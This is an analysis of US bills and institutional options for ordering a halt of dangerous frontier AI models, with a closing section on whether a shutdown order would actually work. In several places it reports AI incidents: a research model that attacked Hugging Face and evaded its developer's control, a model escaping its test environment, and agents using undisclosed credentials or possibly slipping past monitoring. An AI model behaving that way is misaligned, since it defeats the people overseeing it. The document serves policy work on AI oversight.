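The AI Kill Switch Act would put DHS in charge of a halt, but the other leading proposals in Congress would give that role to the Commerce Department. These are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who should run the evaluations and whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

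### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first version, H.R. 9925, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which treats state law differently but still relies on private organizations to assess models.

The July version covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below.

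| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
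| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. This official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

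The duty to report incidents is broader than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control and any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. It could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does.

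That is a hard judgment. If a model would speed up drug research but had a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody start a deadly epidemic, two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Verifiers would also have a reason to be lenient, because developers would hire them. The bill tries to counter this by revoking a verifier's license if a model it approved turns out to be too risky. The verifier could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

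The verifier could not halt a model itself. The July version gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce:

1. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending, has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
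3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The company can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington.

The Secretary could presumably also act without a referral, for example on a warning from an intelligence agency. An order could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, so it could stop a training run or the use of an unreleased research model. But the order would apply to the developer, and the summary lists no power to issue orders to a company that only hosts the model.

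If Commerce had used this procedure against Anthropic on June 12, the provisional order would have expired by July 27. Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and what the company had to do to get it lifted. But Commerce might not have been able to issue the order, because the published evidence about the Fable 5 jailbreak falls well short of showing an impending catastrophe. The OpenAI incident comes closer because evading a developer's control is one of the behaviors the definition lists, but Commerce would still have needed to show a real prospect of mass casualties or enormous damage.

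Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have already happened, this standard would let Commerce act on a dangerous test result before anybody was hurt, but only if the possible harm was very large.

The July version would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export control letter for that reason, though it might still justify one on other grounds, such as use by a foreign military. DHS could not issue its own orders for that reason either, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted to pass both.

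A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer identifies its own risk thresholds.

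### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have independent verification organizations assess models.

The July FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. A developer can release its model under the FRONTIER Act unless the Secretary steps in, but must wait for approval under the MONITOR Act. An understaffed regulator would therefore let too many models through under the FRONTIER Act and hold too many back under the MONITOR Act.

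The voluntary scheme already works somewhat like licensing for the largest developers, as the case of GPT-5.6 showed. A statute would at least give officials clear authority for it and make the rules public. But approval before release would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

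The Secretary would also have targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs describes it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). This sounds like a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophe, though the final bill's wording will matter. The outline also provides for incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for companies.

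Two other parts of the draft go further than the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts:

- **Liability.** Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule to recover the cost of the July break-in from OpenAI. This would not halt a model, but it would give a company a financial reason to stop a suspicious test early.
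- **Limits on pace.** CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep to those limits. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. For example, it might cap the computing power for the next training run, or require a person to approve each experiment that an AI researcher proposes. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

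A narrower bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research on their own. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* cites an AI system's escape from its test environment the month before. This monitoring would give officials some evidence for setting limits on pace, which they would otherwise set largely by guesswork.

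The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the president signed the bill. If that happened in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would probably not have evaluators inside the companies to say when a halt was necessary.

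### Should the government run the tests?

The SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts use private ones. The case for private verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well enough to call it safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that licensing would turn a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, into an industry and attract money and talent to the problem. Several competing verifiers might also find dangers that a single agency would miss.

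The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier developers. With so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. The small number also worsens private verifiers' conflict of interest, because a verifier that upset one client might lose a fifth of its possible business. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers remain independent.

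But government testers can come under pressure too, as CAISI's critics fear. Private verifiers seem better suited to developing new tests, while the decision to halt a model may depend on classified information that only government staff can see. Either way, developers should not be able to choose who evaluates their models, but the July FRONTIER Act appears to let them.

### Approval before release and emergency power after it

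A pre-release review keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it, while an emergency power lets an official stop a model that is already running. The review gives testers time, and a delay does little damage because no hospital or bank depends on the model yet. In an emergency, officials may know exactly what has gone wrong but have only hours to respond, and a mistaken shutdown cuts off everyone who uses the model.

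The events of 2026 show why a country could want both. Testing before launch did not prevent the Fable 5 jailbreak, and a formal approval process might well have missed it, so officials would still have needed a way to respond afterward. Officials delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, which inconvenienced customers but did not take away a tool they already used.

Aviation regulators can both certify aircraft before they enter service and ground them afterward. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, then grounded it in 2019 after two crashes exposed a dangerous fault in its flight control system. Certification had failed to catch the fault, so the agency needed the power to ground the plane. But without certification, it would have discovered many more faults through accidents.

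Each power also makes the other easier to use. A regulator that can withdraw a model later takes less risk by approving it sooner. The staff who tested a model before release will understand it better if something goes wrong.

The main drawback of a gate is that the government needs enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the testing requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. The problem would be worse under the SAFE AI Act because evaluators would also test models before internal use. An emergency power needs fewer staff day to day, but it is of little use if nobody in government understands the model.

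The European Union has an emergency power but no general approval requirement. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these demands "requests", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal applies only to the European market, so it would not stop an American developer from serving Americans or testing the model in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and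 follow safety frameworks, but there is much less agreement about who should be able to order a halt.

### Earlier and smaller proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have written CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes published safety plans, incident reports to federal and state regulators, third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines and injunctions.

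Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, but that it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July FRONTIER Act added those cases back.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, under which Commerce would alert congressional leaders to serious incidents, deals mainly with detection.

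In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department as the regulator. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and a company that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

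Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce his own kill switch bill and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

### What would happen to state laws?

Congress can preempt state laws (replace them with a federal rule) or set a minimum standard and let states go further. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption would make the bill do more harm than good as written.

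The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes this as precedence over new state laws. But Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws states had already passed, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it is unclear how much of those laws would have survived.

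None of the three areas clearly includes a state power to halt a model. Even under the July version, California might therefore have been able to give itself the emergency shutdown power that its governor's office recommended in November.

All three current proposals would let stronger state laws stand. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan turned the preemption clause in the revised FRONTIER Act into a federal floor. Jacobs likewise calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

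Opponents of this approach want one set of rules for the whole country. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law should replace state rules because differing rules are costly and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

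The estimate also has little bearing on frontier safety, because it covers state AI laws in general. The group counted 131 that states enacted in 2025 alone. Complying with the three state reporting laws for frontier developers probably costs little for a company that spends billions on training. The argument for uniform rules would be stronger if several states could halt models, since developers could then receive conflicting orders during the same emergency.

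### Prospects in 2027

Like the AI Kill Switch Act, these bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

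Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most bills will still need Republican support to get 60 votes in the Senate, as well as Trump's signature. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with federal rules that leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act may have the best chance of passing because it requires the least of developers and its July version had Republican sponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte. He has not formally joined the revised version, whose full text Trahan had not released by late November, but the two are still talking. If they reach a deal, it will probably include preemption.

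The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says the sponsors are seeking advice from experts and the relevant committees. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. Its emergency power might be easier to pass separately than its limits on pace, which developers are likely to fight hardest. The MONITOR Act has been introduced, but it looks the least likely to become law in its present form, because it has no Republican backer and proposes the kind of licensing system that Trump's June order disclaimed.

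The table shows how the main proposals divide the five tasks, using the July terms for the FRONTIER Act. The last row is an inference from each tester's access to the company.

| Task | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a problem | Developers' reports; private verifiers at the largest companies | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies; developers' reports | Energy Department tests |
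| Judging it | Verifiers, then the Secretary of Commerce | Commerce, using verifiers' assessments | Commerce, using government safety standards | Energy Department |
| Ordering a halt | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Commerce, by refusing approval | Secretary of Commerce, by blocking release or by emergency order | No release without testing |
| Carrying it out | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
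| Who could verify it | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators | Energy Department |

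## Who should decide to halt a model?

The bills in Congress would give the decision to halt a model to three different departments: Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy. In June it was unclear which of Commerce, the NSA or the White House had really made the decision. Developers, a new independent agency or the courts could also decide.

Whoever decides should understand the model, act quickly, resist pressure from companies and politicians, and be accountable for mistakes. No candidate has all of these qualities. A judge is independent but knows little about models, while a developer's engineers know their model well but work for the company that sells it. How much each quality matters depends partly on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

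### What a mistake costs

Suppose somebody warns that a popular model is helping attackers break into banks. If the warning is true, the attacks cause $1 billion of harm a day (all figures here are invented). A shutdown would prevent all of the harm but cost the developer and its customers $20 million a day. A restriction, such as blocking new accounts from writing code, would prevent 80% of the harm and cost them $2 million a day.

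Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true. The expected daily cost, in millions of dollars, is:

- 1,000*p* for doing nothing;
- 2 + 200*p* for the restriction, which leaves a fifth of the harm;
- 20 for a shutdown.

The restriction beats doing nothing when 2 + 200*p* is less than 1,000*p*, which is true when the probability *p* is above 0.25%. A shutdown beats the restriction when 20 is less than 2 + 200*p*, which is true when *p* is above 9%.

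| Probability that the warning is true | Do nothing | Restrict | Shut down | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $2.2 million | $20 million | Do nothing |
| 1% | $10 million | $4 million | $20 million | Restrict |
| 5% | $50 million | $12 million | $20 million | Restrict |
| 20% | $200 million | $42 million | $20 million | Shut down |

An official whose only options were a shutdown or no action should shut the model down above 2%. At 5%, the shutdown would cost $8 million a day more than the restriction.

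Deciding on a shutdown takes more expertise than deciding on the restriction. A warning with a one in 400 chance of being true is enough to justify the restriction, so someone can impose it before the investigation is finished. For a shutdown, the decision-maker has to distinguish a warning with a 5% chance of being true from one with a 15% chance, which requires testing and people who know the model.

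The decision also depends on how much of the cost and harm the decision-maker bears. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of a halt but only a twentieth of the harm, because the banks and their customers bear the rest. It would restrict the model only if the warning had more than a 5% chance of being true. It would never shut the model down, because even if it knew the warning was true, a restriction would cost it $12 million a day and a shutdown $20 million. An official might make the opposite mistake. Someone who would take the blame for an attack but bore only a tenth of the cost of a halt would shut the model down if that chance were above 0.9%. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would make the developer's calculation more like the public's.

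The example leaves out irreversible harm, such as the release of a virus or the theft of a copy of a model. It counts harm by the day, as if officials who act a day late allow only one more day of harm. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold for a shutdown would fall from 9% to 0.9%.

It also assumes that a shutdown does the same harm no matter who depends on the model. If hospitals used the model to manage emergency care, or utilities used it to balance the grid, a shutdown could itself kill people. If the shutdown and the restriction each did ten times as much harm, the restriction would remain the better choice until the warning was 90% likely to be true. An official who doesn't know which hospitals use a model could get the decision badly wrong, even with perfect information about the danger.

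Nobody will know the probability that a warning is true to within a few percentage points, and it will change as investigators learn more. That favors restricting the model at first, because it gives investigators time. But if officials restricted models over every warning with a one in 400 chance of being true, 399 out of 400 restrictions would be false alarms. Competitors might also submit weak warnings to slow each other down.

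### The developer first

In October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and urged closer collaboration with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). A few days earlier, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing."

Under this approach, the developer would decide, and the government would step in only if the company refused or failed. The main advantage is speed, since no outside agency could match the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a problem or pause the work. A developer is well placed to impose restrictions that cause little disruption, because it can impose and lift them within minutes.

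Shutdowns are harder to leave to developers because a developer loses revenue by halting its model, while others suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. Federal officials can provide a backup only if they know when to act, and on June 27 none seems to have known about the alert at OpenAI. For this approach to work, companies would have to be required to call a named official if they had not contained a serious incident within a set time, perhaps a few hours.

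### DHS, through CISA

The best reason to choose CISA is that it already works with the hospitals, utilities and local governments that a shutdown would hurt, so it could estimate what they would lose and help them prepare. Neither Commerce nor the NSA has the same ties to civilian infrastructure. CISA also routinely deals with hacking emergencies.

But CISA has lost close to a third of its staff. Around 1,000 workers have left under the Trump administration, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025.

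In August, five members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office to study the workforce cuts at CISA. They felt Congress did not know enough about what the administration had changed (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). The next month, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it has the workforce it needs, much as the military branches do.

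The AI Kill Switch Act would give this smaller agency 90 days to write binding rules for frontier developers. CISA has advised on AI security, but it has no record comparable to CAISI's in testing frontier models. It would have to borrow testers from Commerce or the NSA, or compete with AI companies to hire its own. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government needs to start rebuilding its expertise now.

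### Commerce, through CAISI

Commerce comes closest to having a track record, because CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and the department has taken two models offline. If a developer released a dangerous model tomorrow, CAISI's staff would be more likely than anyone else in the civilian government to have tested it.

There are very few of them, though. According to Rasser, CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July and had received about $30 million since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Anthropic took in the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

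The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April its new director lost the job within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of its parent institute, NIST, was also serving as the center's acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees a weak evaluator as a problem for itself.

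In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set mandatory safety standards and require independent testing. They also want agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape a sandbox, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). CAISI would be an obvious agency to do this testing, but with 30 people it could hardly do much more of it.

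Commerce's other weakness is its lack of independence. The department exists partly to promote American business, and the commerce secretary controls CAISI's leadership. By comparison, federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set safety standards, so buyers can see the evidence themselves. CAISI no longer publishes such evidence about AI models, so the public would have to take its word that a model was dangerous.

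### The NSA

The NSA probably has the best people to judge the danger of a model that is good at hacking. It employs some of the government's strongest hackers and sees classified intelligence about foreign attackers. It also has less reason than the Commerce Department to worry about a company's sales.

If the NSA could halt models, almost nobody outside the government could check its decisions. The agency already sets the standard for covered models and applies it, so halting them would be a third role. It also conducts its own hacking operations, so it might want to use the model it was judging. Its expertise in hacking would help less if a model were giving advice on biological weapons or manipulating its own developer's research.

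Congress might also hesitate to let the NSA, a military intelligence agency, switch off a service that millions of Americans use. The NSA seems better suited to advising whoever makes the decision.

### Does the Super Intelligence Force change who leads?

Trump's October announcement assigned the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The group's report should also determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), which could include deciding who orders a halt.

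Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, told the Wall Street Journal that Trump wanted it to keep the United States ahead in advanced AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026). The title of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gives another aim. The same officials would therefore have to weigh a model's danger against the administration's wish to stay ahead and prevent overregulation.

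The task force has three committees, as 杨 reports in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*:

| Committee | Head | Head's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Enforcement and accountability | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission |

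Kupor is an odd choice because his agency, the Office of Personnel Management, handles federal hiring. CISA, which has the relationships this committee needs, is not on the task force. But Kupor could help with the shortage of experts. In its June order, the White House told his agency to expand its hiring program for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days.

Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a response committee led by Michael would give it a neutral hearing. Rasser notes that Michael called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media during the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

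The task force reports to Trump and chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That makes the White House more likely to be the one that decides to halt a model, as it seems to have been in June. But a presidential task force can't create legal powers for itself. It would still have to ask Commerce to send a letter, the FTC to sue or the developer to cooperate. Its formal term is also only 120 days, so Trump would have to extend that term before the task force could take on the job permanently.

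A White House decision would be quick, and the president is accountable to voters. But it would also be the least protected from politics, and voters can't judge a decision if the evidence stays secret.

### A court

A judge would be the most independent choice. Federal judges serve for life, have no stake in a model's success and normally hear from both sides. They also explain their decisions, and the losing side can appeal.

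The main objections to having a court decide are that it could act too slowly and that judges may lack the technical knowledge. A court can't investigate on its own, so a government agency would first have to detect the problem and bring a case. The judge would then depend on each side's experts, who might disagree about tests that no court has seen before.

Surveillance law partly solves this problem. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears classified evidence in secret, and in an emergency the Attorney General can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. Congress could similarly let an agency halt a model immediately but require a judge's approval within a week. Unlike most surveillance targets, the developer would know about the order, so it could argue its side.

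Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the company would have to start the case itself, which it might be reluctant to do.

### Rasser's proposal

Martijn Rasser, of the think tank the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create a new agency to review AI security. He distinguishes two problems that officials faced in June: the government had no trusted body to evaluate the claim about Fable 5, and it had no suitable law for acting on the result. If Congress created a testing agency without legal power, officials would turn to export controls again. Giving officials that power without good testing could lead to orders based on weak evidence.

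CAISI would become the technical core of the new agency. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release, with outside experts validating the findings. For a credible and acute threat, it would follow an emergency procedure:

1. The agency reviews the specific claim within 72 hours.
2. If the claim holds up, it issues a temporary order that is proportionate to the danger.
3. Independent experts validate the finding.
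4. The agency publishes or files a written determination within 30 days.
5. If it misses a deadline, the order lapses.

The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review the result. The agency could order measures short of a shutdown. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could limit access and require more detailed logs. If a model had a dangerous ability and users could get past its safeguards, the agency could restrict it until the developer fixed the safeguards.

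Critics worry that such an agency would end up serving the AI companies it regulates. Rasser replies that this describes the present system, in which the outcome can depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". The agency would have public funding instead of industry fees, rules on conflicts of interest, several competing outside evaluators and waiting periods before staff could take industry jobs. The Government Accountability Office would review its work, and it would close unless Congress renewed it.

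This reply is convincing about June but less so about the long run. There are only a few places to learn how frontier models work, so most of the agency's experts would have worked for a developer or would hope to.

Rasser concedes that critics are right to worry about political influence over CAISI as it exists, since the commerce secretary can remove its leaders at will. Rasser proposes giving the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and protecting its budget. But fixed terms only help if a president respects them. Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, although the commission's founding law lets a president remove them only for specific failings. Requiring the agency to publish written findings may be a stronger protection, because a politically motivated order would then be harder to defend.

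One objection is that nobody could do a credible review in 72 hours, since developers test their own models for months. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one claim against what it had learned before the model's release. Such a check would probably have worked for Fable 5, because testers could have tried Amazon's prompts on weaker models in a day or two.

The agency would have found it much harder to assess the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face, because it would have had no earlier review for comparison. For such models, the agency would need earlier access, perhaps through evaluators inside the company.

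The procedure could also let a dangerous model keep running for three days, because the temporary order comes only after the 72-hour review. With the invented numbers above, waiting three days on a 5% warning has an expected cost of $150 million, compared with $36 million if the agency restricts the model from the start. Congress could fix this by letting the agency impose a mild restriction as soon as it receives a credible warning, and requiring the 72-hour review only for stronger restrictions.

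The 30-day deadline would have made no difference in June, because Commerce lifted its restrictions after 18 days. It would matter more in a longer dispute, where officials could otherwise keep a model offline by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and have to let a dangerous model return.

The plan's success would therefore depend on staffing. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The new agency could pay more than normal government salaries and borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories. It would also have its own secure computers for classified tests.

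### Comparing the candidates

These ratings are judgments based on the agencies as they stood in late 2026, except for the new agency, which exists only as a proposal.

| Decision-maker | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own model, weaker on classified threats | Minutes | Weak, because it pays for a halt | Mainly to its owners |
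| DHS, through CISA | Good on infrastructure, limited on models | Hours | Few commercial ties, but political leadership | Congress and the courts |
| Commerce, through CAISI | Good on models, but about 30 staff | About a day in June | Weak, because it promotes business and has political leadership | Congress; export law limits court review |
| NSA | Best on hacking, narrower on other dangers | Hours | Few commercial ties, but its own uses for a model | Weak, because most of its work is secret |
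| New agency | Good if Congress pays for it | Up to 72 hours | Good if presidents respect fixed terms | Written findings and the courts |
| Court | Depends on experts | A day or more | Best | Published reasons and appeals, except for secret evidence |

The comparison suggests that who decides should depend on how severe the measure is. Developers should be able to restrict their own models immediately, since a false alarm would do little harm, and should have to report it when they do. A public official who would not lose money from a shutdown should decide whether to order one, and a judge should review the order within days.

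Rasser's agency looks like the best place for that official in the long run, but Congress would need some time to create it, and hiring its staff would take longer. Until then, Commerce is probably the least bad choice, because its staff have tested the most models. It would need far more staff, and it should have to consult CISA before cutting off a model that hospitals or utilities use. DHS would become a stronger candidate if it rebuilt CISA and took on CAISI's testers, since it could then judge both the danger of a model and the damage from shutting it down.

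## Would an order stop the model?

Those who order a halt depend on other people to carry it out. In June 2026 this was fairly easy because Anthropic knew where Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were running, and it took them offline in less than five hours. An order is less likely to work when copies run on machines outside the developer's control, and less likely still if the model acts to prevent its shutdown.

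Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Companies are experimenting with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

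*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an out-of-control model by cutting its electricity. It also criticizes current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

### Six levels of response

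Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. The table's first three columns follow their paper, and the last is an inference from the laws and bills already described.

| Level | Who has to act | Why it may fail | Whom a federal order could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, deployer | The model hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough | Nobody yet, because officials don't know of a problem |
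| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and canceling of credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about | Nobody; this level depends on consent |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | The developer: partly under export law, more fully under the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 4. Shutdown of the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The operator, through a court |
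| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, the data center operator | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough | Each company separately, under laws that are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | The utility, under emergency powers untested for this purpose |

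The first two levels already show signs of trouble. According to Colgan and colleagues, agents in tests may have been able to get around monitoring, and agents have used credentials their operators did not know about. The third level can be difficult even for a developer using its own machines. OpenAI ended all work on its rogue research model on July 25, then found and shut down another version four days later.

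Up to the third level, the developer only has to search its own records and those of its hosts. From the fourth level on, someone has to find the building where the model is running, and no federal agency clearly has that job. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have produced it.

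The paper gives four reasons why officials might reach the last level. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the system is acting on its own. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. RAND found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

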